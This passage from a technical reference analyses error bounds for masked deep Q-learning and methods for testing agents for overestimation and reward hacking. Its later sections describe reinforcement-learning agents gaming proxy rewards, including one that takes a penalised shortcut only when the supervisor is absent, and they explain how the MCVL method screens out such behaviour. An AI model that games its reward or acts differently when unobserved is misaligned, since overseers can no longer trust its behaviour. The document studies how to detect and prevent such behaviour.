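With an exact table, every round of the masked update brings the values closer to Q⋆. A deep network can only approximate each round, but if it fits every update closely enough on the state-action pairs that matter, the final policy's loss of return is bounded. Training may not achieve such a fit, and the values may not converge.

The most precise results are still for tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions and use no function approximation. Chen, Chi and colleagues mainly cover these problems in their monograph, and they note that researchers have only recently settled how much data several of the basic ones require. Even in this setting, standard Q-learning needs more data than the best methods in some cases.

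### How fitting errors add up

Let T be the exact masked update. Suppose that in every round the new network Q_{k+1} differs from TQ_k by at most e on every allowed pair. Since T multiplies distances by at most γ,

‖Q_{k+1} − Q⋆‖ ≤ ‖Q_{k+1} − TQ_k‖ + ‖TQ_k − TQ⋆‖ ≤ e + γ‖Q_k − Q⋆‖.

Over many rounds the errors add up to e + γe + γ²e + …, so the distance from Q⋆ falls to at most e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.1. The values can keep moving within that distance of Q⋆ forever.

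Now let the agent act greedily on values that are within d of Q⋆. In state s it picks action a, although a* is the best. It can make this mistake only if the network overrates a, by at most d, or underrates a*, by at most d, so a is worse than a* by at most 2d. The agent can make another mistake of this size in the next state. If L(s) is the total loss from state s, then

L(s) ≤ 2d + γ · E[L(s′)], and therefore L(s) ≤ 2d/(1 − γ).

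Substituting e/(1 − γ) for d gives

loss ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)².

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, so an error of 0.01 per round could reduce the return by a fifth of that maximum. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because no return exceeds 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at this discount factor, e could be no larger than 0.00005.

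The bound is smaller if the network stops changing, because its values then satisfy the Bellman equation to within e for both the best policy and the greedy one. The values are therefore within e/(1 − γ) of both policies' true values, so the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example. The larger bound also holds if the network never stops changing.

### Coverage of the pairs that matter

These bounds use the largest error over all allowed pairs, but training minimises an average error over the data. A low average can hide a large error on a pair that is rare in the data but that the learned policy visits often. The coverage coefficient, or concentrability, measures how much more often a pair occurs under a policy than in the training data.

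Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of learning theory, use the following version. Let ϱ(s, a) be the share of the data at a given pair, and let ν(s, a) be the probability that some sequence of policies reaches that pair after m steps. The coefficient for m steps is the largest value, over all such sequences, of

c_m = √( Σ ν(s, a)² / ϱ(s, a) ).

The average error at the state-action pairs that the policies reach after m steps is then at most c_m times the root-mean-square error on the data. For example, if a policy always reaches the same pair after m steps, and that pair makes up 1% of the data, then c_m = √(1/0.01) = 10, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1 at that pair. If the pair is missing from the data, c_m is infinite.

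The overall coefficient C is a weighted average of the c_m, with weights (1 − γ)² m γᵐ⁻¹, which add up to 1. After J rounds of fitting, the review bounds the expected loss by

2γC/(1 − γ)² · (largest fitting error of any round) + 4γᴶ⁺¹R_max/(1 − γ)²

where the fitting error is a root-mean-square error on the data and R_max is the largest reward. The factor of 2/(1 − γ)² is familiar, and C is the price of measuring errors on the data instead of everywhere. The last term is what remains of the starting error. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, it falls below 0.1 after 78 rounds.

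The review assumes one fixed action set, so it matters where the proof uses the errors. In any state, the maxima of two Q-functions differ by no more than the functions themselves differ at one of their two greedy actions. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, uses this fact to build a comparison policy that takes whichever of the two greedy actions gives the larger difference in each state. With a masked target, both greedy actions belong to A(s′), so the comparison policy chooses only allowed actions. The network therefore needs to be accurate only on allowed state-action pairs, and the data need to cover only those pairs.

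Without the mask, the greedy action may be an excluded one, such as c in the stop/go example, so the coefficient must account for policies that take c. An agent that never takes c has no data on it, which makes the coefficient infinite however well the network fits everything else. Learning may still succeed, since a low output for c does no harm, but we can no longer rule out failure from the data. Recording a failed attempt at every excluded action in every reachable state would make the coefficient finite, but this is seldom practical, and for unsafe actions it would require attempting what the exclusion is meant to prevent.

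The coefficient remains infinite even with a mask if an allowed action is missing from the data. The offline methods that restrict the target to supported actions avoid this problem by optimizing only over policies the data cover.

### How an excluded output can make learning diverge

In the original stop/go example, the output for c stayed at 3, so the damage was limited. A constructed extension lets training on b change the output for c as well, as happens when the two share weights:

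Q(s′, c) = 0.5 + k · Q(s′, b)

The number k says how strongly the output for c follows the output for b. As before, b gives a reward of 0.1 and returns to s′, γ is 0.9, and the correct value of b is 1.0. If x is the current value of b, the unmasked update replaces it with

0.1 + 0.9 · max(x, 0.5 + kx).

When the output for c is larger, this equals 0.55 + 0.9kx, and x settles at 0.55/(1 − 0.9k) as long as 0.9k is below 1. The table shows the result for several values of k. The correct values are 0.9 for "go" and 2 for "stop".

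| k | Q(s′, b) without a mask | Q(s, go) without a mask | Choice at s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | stop |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.86 | stop |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | go |
| 1.1 | 55 | 54.9 | go |
| 1.2 | grows without limit | grows without limit | go |

With k = 0.8, the value of b is nearly twice what it should be, although the agent still makes the right choice at s. With k = 1.2, each round multiplies the value by 1.08 and adds 0.55. Starting from zero, it reaches 8 after 10 rounds and 316 after 50, even though the agent can never earn more than 1 in that state. With a masked target, the update is 0.1 + 0.9x for every k, and the value settles at 1.0.

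The divergence at k = 1.2 occurs only when approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined. Data is off-policy when it comes from a different policy than the one the target evaluates.

Without approximation, b and c would have separate entries in a table. Training on b would not change c's entry, and the error would stay bounded, as it did in the original example.

Without bootstrapping, the learner would train b towards the observed return of 1.0. The output for c would be 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. This is still too high if the attempt would earn nothing, but no target would use it.

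The data are off-policy because the target assumes that the agent will take c, while every record at s′ shows b. Suppose instead that a share p of these records show attempts at c that earn nothing and end the episode. Let one weight w produce both outputs, w for b and 0.5 + 1.2w for c. On average, a gradient step then changes w in proportion to

(1 − p)(0.55 + 0.08w) − 1.2p(0.5 + 1.2w).

The first term comes from the records of b and increases w, while the second comes from the failed attempts and decreases it. The growth stops once p exceeds 5.3%. The value of b settles at 6.0 with p = 10% and at 1.4 with p = 20%. A single weight cannot fit both actions, so the value does not generally settle at 1.0.

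The mask stops the divergence here only because it excludes c. It would not stop the similar loop that can arise when an allowed action never appears in a fixed dataset.

### How much data a network needs

Neural fitted Q-iteration is the easiest version of deep Q-learning to analyse. In each of J rounds, the learner collects a fresh batch of n transitions, computes the update targets with the previous network held fixed, and fits a new network to them by least squares. The batch must be fresh so that the average target for a state-action pair equals the exact update of the previous network. If the learner reused data, the previous network would already have been fitted to the same random outcomes.

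Jiao and colleagues divide the error of each fit into three parts by cause. The network may be unable to represent the exact update, the batch may be unrepresentative, or training may stop before it finds the best fit. More data reduces only the error from an unrepresentative batch, so the network has to grow with the batch.

As the review restates it, the analysis by Fan and co-authors gives an expected loss that shrinks in proportion to

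n^(−β/(2β + d_S))

apart from logarithmic factors and the remainder of the starting error. Here d_S is the number of state variables. The number β measures smoothness, roughly how many times the exact updates can be differentiated. The assumptions are:

- one finite action set, the same in every state
- independent transitions, with fresh data in each round
- exact updates that are equally smooth in every round
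- a finite coverage coefficient

The rate depends heavily on the number of state variables. With β = 2 and four state variables, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the loss takes 16 times as much data. With 20 state variables, it takes 4,096 times as much, or about 4 million times as much if the updates are only smooth enough for β = 1.

The review derives another rate, based on work by Feng and co-authors, that allows very wide networks and correlated transitions within each batch. Its exponent is −β/(4β + 2d + 2), where d counts both state and action variables. With β = 2, four state variables and one action variable, halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much data. The analysis limits the size of the weights instead of their number, which suits modern networks better, but it still assumes that training finds the best possible fit in every round.

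Neither result describes an ordinary DQN, which samples repeatedly from one replay memory and takes a limited number of gradient steps between target-network updates. The constants are also large. The multiplier in the rate for wide networks includes γCR_max/(1 − γ)³, which, with C = R_max = 1, is 900 for γ = 0.9 and 990,000 for γ = 0.99. Practitioners can use the rates to judge which kinds of problem need much more data, but not to choose a sample size.

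### When the allowed set changes abruptly

The smoothness assumption can fail when the set of allowed actions depends on the state. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot may cross a bridge only if its battery is at least half full. Crossing earns 10, turning back earns 2, and either action ends the task. The value at the bridge therefore jumps from 2 at a charge of 0.499 to 10 at a charge of 0.5.

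When the action set depends on the state, the maximum Q-value can jump between two almost identical states because the best action may be available in only one of them. This can happen even if each action's value is constant across states. It cannot happen with a fixed action set and continuous Q-values, because the maximum then changes between two states by no more than the largest change in any action's value.

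Bootstrapping carries the jump back to earlier states. Suppose driving from the depot to the bridge uses exactly 0.1 of the charge, and γ is 0.9. The value of driving then jumps from 1.8 to 9 at a depot charge of 0.6, although the robot has the same allowed actions on both sides. Most networks compute continuous functions, and a continuous function must be wrong by at least 3.6 somewhere near the jump. A larger network or longer training can't reduce this minimum error, so the bound based on the largest error becomes useless.

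The average error can still be small. If the network replaces the jump with a steep ramp 0.01 wide, and the charges in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.21. The coverage-based bound can therefore still be informative, but Fan and co-authors' rate does not apply because the exact update is not smooth.

Random transitions can restore the smoothness. If the charge used on the way varies with a normal distribution, the value of driving is

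0.9 · (2 + 8 · P(charge on arrival ≥ 0.5)).

This probability rises smoothly with the charge at the depot. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the steepest slope is about 57, and with 0.01 it is about 287. The less random the transition, the steeper the function the network has to fit. Randomness in the action set also has a smoothing effect. If the chance that the bridge is open rises smoothly with the charge, the expected maximum also changes smoothly.

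The key condition is that the probability density of the next state changes smoothly with the current state. A weaker form of continuity is enough when the action set is fixed. For example, *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) prepares an agent for the worst transition probabilities close to an estimate. It assumes a finite action set, rewards that change at a limited rate, and a next-state distribution that shifts continuously with the current state. A drive that uses exactly 0.1 of charge satisfies the last assumption, since a small change in charge at the depot causes an equal change at the bridge. But the drive still carries the jump in value at the bridge back to the depot in full.

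### Deep V-learning

In deep V-learning, the network learns only a state value V(s) and has no separate outputs for actions. To choose an action, the agent uses a predictive model of the environment to score each action as the predicted reward plus γ times the value of the predicted next state, then picks the action with the highest score. Researchers have used this design for robot navigation. Excluded actions have no untrained outputs in this design, but the agent still needs a mask because the model will also predict outcomes for impossible moves.

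The update target is the reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed the action actually taken. It therefore reflects what the agent did, including its mistakes and random moves, and on average it is no higher than the target for the best action. Kolomeytsev divides the difference between the learned update and the exact one into six errors:

| Error | Cause |
|---|---|
| Fitting | The network does not match the average target in each state |
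| Transition reuse | The learner trains repeatedly on the same recorded outcomes, which may be unrepresentative |
| Target construction | The target uses an outdated network, or a predicted next state instead of the observed one |
| Replay | The stored actions come from earlier policies |
| Action selection | The acting network has drifted from the target network, or the model scores actions wrongly |
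| Exploration | Random actions are worse on average than the best one |

For example, if the best action is worth 5, a random one is worth 2 on average, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time, exploration lowers the average target by 0.3.

The framework assumes tasks of at most H steps and includes the number of remaining steps in the state. The expected loss is then at most a weighted sum of the six errors over the last H − 1 updates, plus a term for the starting values that is zero after H − 1 updates. Older errors don't affect the bound because each step backwards through the targets uses up one of the remaining steps.

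The weights depend on coverage, which is harder to achieve over a long horizon because one data set has to include states with every number of steps remaining. If γ is close to 1, some policy is likely to survive to every step, and the learner measures errors by their mean square, the sum of the weights grows at least in proportion to H^2.5. It need only grow in proportion to H² if the learner can sample states separately for each number of remaining steps.

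**Action gaps.** A wrong score does harm only if it changes the agent's choice. Let Λ be the largest error in the scores, including the drift of the acting network. The agent can pick the wrong action only in states where the best action leads the next best by at most 2Λ, and the mistake costs at most 2Λ. Suppose the share of states with a lead of u or less is at most Mu^α, where M and α are constants. Averaging the p-th power of the cost over the states and taking the p-th root gives an action-selection error of at most

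M^(1/p) · (2Λ)^(1 + α/p).

With Λ = 0.05, M = 1 and α = 1, the average error (p = 1) is at most 0.01, compared with 0.1 without the assumption about gaps. The root-mean-square error (p = 2) is at most 0.032. Better coverage allows a smaller p. We can use p = 1 if the ratio of how often a policy visits a state to how often the data does is bounded over all states, but need p = 2 if only the mean square of that ratio is bounded. Kolomeytsev gives a construction that attains the exponent, so it can't be improved for a single update.

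More training does not remove an error in the model. Kolomeytsev shows this in a three-step problem with two actions and rewards of at most 1, where the score is wrong by η < γ/2 and every other error is zero. However many updates follow, the loss stays arbitrarily close to 2γη, which is 0.18 for η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

The framework's main bound applies to a policy that chooses actions using the true transition probabilities, so nobody can deploy it directly, although further results cover approximate scores. Kolomeytsev proves that the expected loss goes to zero for an idealised procedure with exact scores and a simulator that can restart from chosen states. For the practical version with a replay memory, the framework only identifies which errors would have to shrink for the loss to do the same.

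It also assumes one fixed, finite set of at least two actions. If the set changed, the action gap would have to compare only allowed actions, and a state with a single allowed action would have no gap. Two allowed actions with identical effects have a gap of zero everywhere, which violates the gap assumption for any positive α even though choosing between them is harmless.

The smoothness assumption would also need attention. Kolomeytsev's network has a separate output for each number of remaining steps, so the values have to be smooth only among states with the same number of steps left. Separate outputs for each allowed set would similarly isolate the jump at the bridge, but not the one at the depot, where the allowed set does not change.

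### Choices that no single network can make

The error bounds count a network's limited capacity only as error in fitting the values. Limited capacity also restricts which policies the agent can follow, and the update does not account for this. The update takes the best action in each next state separately. If no setting of the weights makes all those actions greedy at once, the learner trains on values that no policy it can represent will achieve. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias.

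Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state, action a₂ moves the agent one state to the right, and in the last state it earns 2 and ends the episode. Action a₁ ends the episode without a reward, except in the first state, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent straight to the last state. The value function has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

| State | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ |
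|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

The best policy takes a₂ everywhere and earns 2. But preferring a₂ in state 2 requires a positive θ₁, and preferring it in state 3 requires a negative θ₁, so no choice of weights produces this policy. The best policy that the weights can produce, with values −2 and 0.5, takes a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

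Q-learning does not find these weights. If θ₁ is negative, a₂ looks good in state 3, so the update raises the value of a₂ in state 2. This pushes θ₁ up, which lowers the state 3 value that the update relied on. When the agent takes random actions half the time, the weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. The greedy policy then takes a₁ in both state 1 and state 4 and earns only 0.3.

The predicted value in the first state is 0.279, slightly below the 0.3 that the policy earns. Comparing predicted and obtained returns at the start would therefore show no overestimation, even though the agent earns 40% less than it could have.

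Lu and colleagues distinguish delusional bias from the bias of a maximum over noisy estimates, which double Q-learning addresses. Delusional bias can occur without noise, and more data does not remove it. A larger network can represent more combinations of choices, but any network of fixed size has some combination it cannot represent. The bias can also make the values diverge, and Lu and colleagues give an example in which removing it restores convergence.

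A further test used grid worlds with 16 and 25 squares and value functions with four and five random features. Ordinary value iteration and Q-learning produced policies that earned nothing in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger. The same class of value functions could represent policies close to the overall best.

Lu and colleagues' remedy keeps several values for each state-action pair, each with the set of weights that would justify it. When an update combines values from different states, the program intersects their sets and drops any combination that no weights can satisfy. With exact tables of these values, the method finds the best policy in the class. It must test whether some weights can produce a given list of choices, which is easy for linear functions but NP-hard for deep networks, so no efficient general method is known. Lu and colleagues also suggest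 approximations that need less computation, and they leave open how common the bias is in practice.

An unmasked target is a simple case of their definition, since it relies on an excluded action that no permitted policy takes. Masking fully fixes this case because the agent can choose from A(s) in each state independently of its choices in other states. If a rule links states, as the limit on lane changes does, the state must also record recent lane changes. Otherwise, the update will again combine choices that no permitted policy can make together.

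In the same paper, Lu and colleagues warn against judging a policy by its Bellman error, the amount by which a value function fails to satisfy its Bellman equation. The usual bound on the loss is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error, as above for a network that stops changing. They consider such bounds too loose for most practical purposes, and their method may allow a larger Bellman error to get a better policy.

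### When the masked update is not a contraction

The bounds for Q-functions assume that the exact update is a contraction. Learned masks can undermine this assumption by making the set of allowed actions depend on the estimates. Large action sets can also undermine it by making the exact maximum impractical to compute.

The set of allowed actions can depend on the agent's own estimates. In a constructed example, a machine can run fast or slowly. Running fast earns more but causes 1 unit of wear per step, while running slowly causes none. A rule allows the fast setting only while the estimated future wear, discounted with γ = 0.9, is at most 5. The agent runs fast whenever the rule allows it, so each update replaces the estimate x with 1 + 0.9x if x is at most 5, and with 0.9x otherwise.

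If the machine always ran fast, the wear would be 10 and the rule would forbid running fast, but if it never did, the wear would be 0 and the rule would allow it. No estimate is therefore consistent with its own mask. Starting from 5, the estimate goes to 5.5, 4.95, 5.46, 4.91 and so on without settling. Two estimates of 4.99 and 5.01 become 5.49 and 4.51 after one update, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.98.

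Freezing the mask until the estimate converges makes each phase a contraction, but in this example it makes the swings larger. The estimate goes to 10, the new mask forbids running fast, the estimate falls to 0, and the next mask allows it again. A gradual rule works better. If the probability of allowing the fast setting falls linearly from 1 at an estimate of 4.5 to 0 at 5.5, the estimate converges to 5 and the machine runs fast half the time. This meets a limit on expected wear, but not one that must hold at every step.

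When an action combines many smaller choices, there may be too many combinations to check for the one with the highest Q-value. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and Wang, 2025) studies a health programme that can treat k people at a time in a network where one person's health affects others'. Choosing 10 people out of 100 allows about 17 trillion combinations. The paper's algorithm builds the group greedily, each time adding the person who raises the Q-value most. If each person adds less value as the group grows, the resulting group has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best group's value.

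Two nearly identical Q-functions can make this procedure choose very different groups. In a constructed example, the program chooses two of three people. Treating Y or Z alone is worth 5, and treating both is worth 10. Treating X alone is worth 5.01, but half of this benefit overlaps with Y's and half with Z's. The program picks X first and ends with a group worth 7.51. If X is worth 4.99 instead, it picks Y and Z and gets 10. The two Q-functions differ by at most 0.02 for any group, but the values of the chosen groups differ by 2.49. Even after discounting with γ = 0.9, this difference is more than 100 times the difference between the Q-functions.

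Zhang, Sun and Wang acknowledge that the usual proof fails for greedy selection. They claim to restore the contraction by treating each addition to the group as a separate step in a larger decision problem. However, repeated updates in that larger problem seem to account for later additions and so find the best group exactly. If so, the proof covers exact maximization, not greedy selection. Their deep-network version is simpler still, scoring each person individually and selecting the k people with the highest scores.

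A guarantee of 63% per update also weakens as updates accumulate. Suppose the best group always earns a reward of 1, so the correct value is 10 with γ = 0.9. If every update achieves only 63% of the maximum, the learned value x converges to the solution of x = 0.632 × (1 + 0.9x), which is 1.47.

A fixed limit on the absolute error is more useful. If the approximate maximum always differs from the exact one by at most *a*, the target changes by at most γ*a*. Adding this to the fitting error *e* gives a bound of 2(*e* + γ*a*)/(1 − γ)², which holds even though the approximate update is not a contraction. The values may never converge, but they stay close to Q⋆.

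## Testing for overestimation and for reward hacking

The error bounds for deep networks depend on fitting errors and coverage that a builder can rarely measure, so checking a particular agent means running it. The agent's score alone doesn't separate overestimation from reward hacking. Three numbers do, if they all come from the same starting states:

1. The predicted return is the highest Q-value among the allowed actions in each starting state, averaged over the states.
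2. The realised proxy return is the discounted sum of training rewards that the agent then collects.
3. The realised true return is the discounted sum of true rewards along the same trajectories.

Reward hacking raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, so the tester also needs a reference policy for comparison, such as the system that the agent will replace. In the constructed cases below, the reference policy earns 6 under both rewards.

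| Predicted | Realised, proxy | Realised, true | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 7 | Overestimation |
| 12 | 12 | 3 | Reward hacking |
| 12 | 7 | 3 | Both |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | Overestimation, and a policy worse than the reference under both rewards |

The reference distinguishes reward hacking from a bad policy. In the last row, the true return is below the proxy return, but the agent has not raised the proxy return above the reference, so it has learned a bad policy. The reference also makes the test usable when the two rewards have different units. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same comparison to a single change of policy.

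The rollouts must measure the same return that the Q-values predict. The agent should act greedily under its mask, without random exploration, and the tester should use the training discount factor and any clipping or scaling of the training rewards. Rollouts that are too short omit later rewards, which can make accurate Q-values look too high. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step 300 can add up to 4.9, while those after step 1,000 add at most 0.004. Estimating the omitted rewards with the agent's own Q-values would introduce the error being tested into the measurement.

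"The same starting state" is ambiguous if the simulator contains facts that the agent can't observe. Suppose a bridge ahead is open half the time, and the Q-value is correct on average. If the tester saves one simulator state in which the bridge is closed and restarts from it 100 times, the Q-value will look too high. The rollout procedure in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) avoids this by drawing a new hidden state that fits the agent's observations for each rollout.

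### How many rollouts

The number of rollouts needed depends on how much returns vary and how small a gap matters. If the difference between predicted and realised return has standard deviation σ across rollouts, estimating its mean to within ±h at 95% confidence takes about (1.96σ/h)² independent rollouts. With σ = 5, that is 96 rollouts for a margin of 1 and 384 for a margin of 0.5. A pilot of about 30 rollouts gives a rough estimate of σ. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible returns instead of σ, but it requires about 18,400 rollouts for a margin of 1 if returns can lie anywhere between 0 and 100.

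Comparing two policies takes fewer rollouts if both start from the same states and use the same random seeds, because much of the random variation cancels. With k rollouts per policy, Opryshko and colleagues bound the variance of the difference by 2σ²/k. They used 20 rollouts by default and 100 in a task with many random events. If σ = 5, the standard deviation of the difference is at most 1.6 with 20 rollouts and 0.7 with 100.

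Detecting rare exploits takes more rollouts. If an agent hacks its reward in 1% of episodes, there is an 82% chance that 20 rollouts will include no hack, and it takes 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

More rollouts of one agent also do not show how often training produces such an agent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore recommends reporting the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

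An imperfect simulator can put policies in the wrong order no matter how many rollouts the tester runs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a tight bound on such reversals. If γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability of the next state, then one policy can't beat another by more than about 9 in the simulator and also lose to it by more than about 9 in reality. Returns can reach 100 here, so even this small error allows a serious reversal.

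### When nobody can measure the true objective

It is often impractical to measure the true objective in every episode. People can then grade a random sample, and the same formula gives the margin of error. Grading only the highest-scoring episodes is a good way to find exploits, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they occur.

An easier but partial measure is to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. In one of its examples, a drone earns a coverage reward by hovering near users while draining its battery dangerously. Logging the battery level would reveal this, but such metrics can reveal only failures that someone anticipated.

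*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, suggests looking for anomalies in an agent's behaviour. An unusual strategy may also be a better one, so an anomaly is a reason to grade the episode. A tester who suspects a particular exploit can disable it in a simulator to measure how much of the proxy return depends on it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards that are uncertain because several Q-networks disagree or human ratings vary. The method assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a quantity that grows with this uncertainty. This assumption is plausible for a reward model in unfamiliar states, but not for the boat that circles to collect power-ups. With enough experience, all the networks would agree on the value of the power-ups, because the game does reward collecting them.

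If none of these options is available, the tester can report only the predicted return and the proxy return. If both are 12, the value function does not overestimate the proxy return on average from the tested states, but the true return could equally be 12 or 3.

### Checks for changing action sets

In the stop/go example, "stop" earns 2, the untrained output for the excluded action c is 3, and "go" is worth 0.9. The table compares a program that masks the update target with one that masks only the agent's choices.

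| Check | Target masked | Target not masked |
|---|---|---|
| How often the unmasked maximum at s′ falls on an excluded action | 100% | 100% |
| Unmasked minus masked maximum at s′ | 3 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 |
| Predicted minus realised return at s | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8 |

**How often the unmasked maximum is excluded.** A high rate means the masks matter, because any code that omits one will often use an excluded output. A high rate can occur even when nothing is wrong. If 95 of 100 outputs belong to excluded actions and all outputs have similar errors and true values, the maximum will fall on an excluded action 95% of the time. A low rate can also mislead if mistakes in the few affected states have serious consequences.

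The gap between the maxima, multiplied by γ, is how much omitting the mask would raise a single update target. However, the faulty program has the smaller gap, because its inflated targets have already raised the value of b towards that of c. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if we know the target is masked.

A more direct test is to add 1,000 to every excluded output, in both the main and the target network, and recompute the targets for a stored batch. If any target changes, a mask is missing. The test can't detect errors in the stored allowed sets.

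**Prediction error by set size.** Grouping prediction errors by the number of actions allowed in the starting state can reveal a bias that the overall average hides. An error that rises with the size of the set suggests that the maximum is selecting estimates that are too high by chance. But states with many options may also come early in an episode, when there is more future reward to predict and so more room for error, so the tester should compare states with similar numbers of steps remaining. Döring and colleagues proved that noisier rewards also increase the bias, so reward variance is worth recording too.

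The expected pattern also depends on the learning method, since Double Q-learning tends to underestimate. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) proposes a method whose bias moves from negative to positive as one parameter increases. The best value of that parameter was 3 with 20 actions and 6 with 80. A value tuned for one action-set size could therefore overcorrect in some states and undercorrect in others.

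Removing the action mask in a simulator shows how much the agent depends on it. A collapse in performance is unsurprising, because training never corrected the network's outputs for excluded actions, and it matters only if the mask might fail in use. The result also depends on how the simulator handles infeasible actions. If an infeasible action only wastes a step, the agent may seem robust even though the same action could break a real machine.

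For unsafe actions, the tester should again record the realised proxy and true returns. If removing the mask raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, as when a driving agent starts running red lights, the reward favours the unsafe action and only the mask prevents it. If the proxy return does not rise, the reward may still favour the unsafe action, because an agent that never trained on running red lights may undervalue it by chance. Training a second agent in the simulator without the mask is a better test of the reward.

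### Which exploits a mask blocks

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit missing constraints in the environment, although the boundary is fuzzy. Fixing the first kind usually requires a better reward, while fixing the second usually requires a bug fix or an explicit constraint, such as an action mask. A mask stops an agent from entering a forbidden cell, but it does not prevent an exploit made entirely of allowed actions, such as steering a boat in circles.

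The theory suggests that masking is unlikely to be a general cure for reward hacking. For any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem of Skalse and colleagues. But this result does not apply if the mask lets the agent randomise among several actions, because the set of possible policies is then infinite. The 2026 paper also shows that allowing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

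An agent can exploit a penalty in the reward by accepting it when it is too small, or by learning when it doesn't apply. In Absent Supervisor, a small grid world, the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell. The observed reward penalizes crossing only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, but the true objective penalizes every crossing. An agent trained on the observed reward learns to take the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Masking moves into the cell would block the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present.

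### Rejecting experience that leads to hacking

Opryshko and colleagues use Absent Supervisor as one of seven tests for Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). Their method screens each new transition before the agent learns from it, and nobody has to identify the exploit in advance. It first trains a Q-function and a model of the reward on seed data that contain no hacking. For each new transition, it then does the following:

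1. Compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, store the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new transition, typically for 5,000 updates in the grid worlds.
3. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states. Score each by the predicted rewards over n steps plus the Q-value at the end, using the current reward model and Q-function for both.
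4. Store the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

The agent and the reward model then take an ordinary training step. Training the copies for many updates is essential because one update barely changes a policy. By the time a single update changes it noticeably, the Q-function and the reward model already assign the hack a high value. A variant that compared the policy before and after each update did not reliably prevent hacking.

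The table lists the seven environments. The last column is an assessment made for this reference, not a result of the paper.

| Environment | How the proxy can be hacked | Could an action mask block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays a spurious +5, but using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way | Yes, by removing moves onto the cell |
| Absent Supervisor | The fine for a shortcut applies only under supervision | Yes |
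| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Yes, by removing moves onto the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes unwanted rocks pay +10 | Yes, by disabling the switch |
| Reacher (robotic arm) | Staying in one small region for 15 steps pays +50 | Only if the state records the time spent there |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Running with hard impacts triggers a sensor bonus | Hard, since it depends on the robot's movement as a whole |
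| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with a low front end triggers a sensor bonus | Hard, for the same reason |

Over ten training runs per environment, the ordinary learners (double DQN in the grid worlds and TD3 for the robots) hacked their rewards. In all seven environments, MCVL achieved true returns comparable to those of an agent trained on the true reward. Replacing rejected rewards with large penalties worked less well than discarding the transitions. Once penalties are in the data, the copies no longer learn the hack, so there is less for the comparison to detect.

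A simpler baseline weakens the case for screening every transition. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions without screening. The resulting agent matched the one with the true reward in five of the seven environments, so clean seed data may account for much of the benefit. In Absent Supervisor, however, nine of the frozen model's ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. The remaining comparison, in Tomato Watering, is unclear because only MCVL had a world model whose predictions the bucket could not distort.

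The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores. If each score is within ε of the policy's true return, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With perfect dynamics and enough rollouts,

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the Q-function. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, as in most of the grid worlds, and illustrative errors of 0.05 and 1, ε is about 1.0. MCVL could then admit a transition that lowers the true return by up to 2. The bound applies to one transition, so repeated small losses could add up.

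An overestimated Q-value at the end of a rollout can also distort the decision, so overestimation can allow reward hacking. If the action set varies by state, the mask must therefore apply in both copies and in the scoring rollouts.

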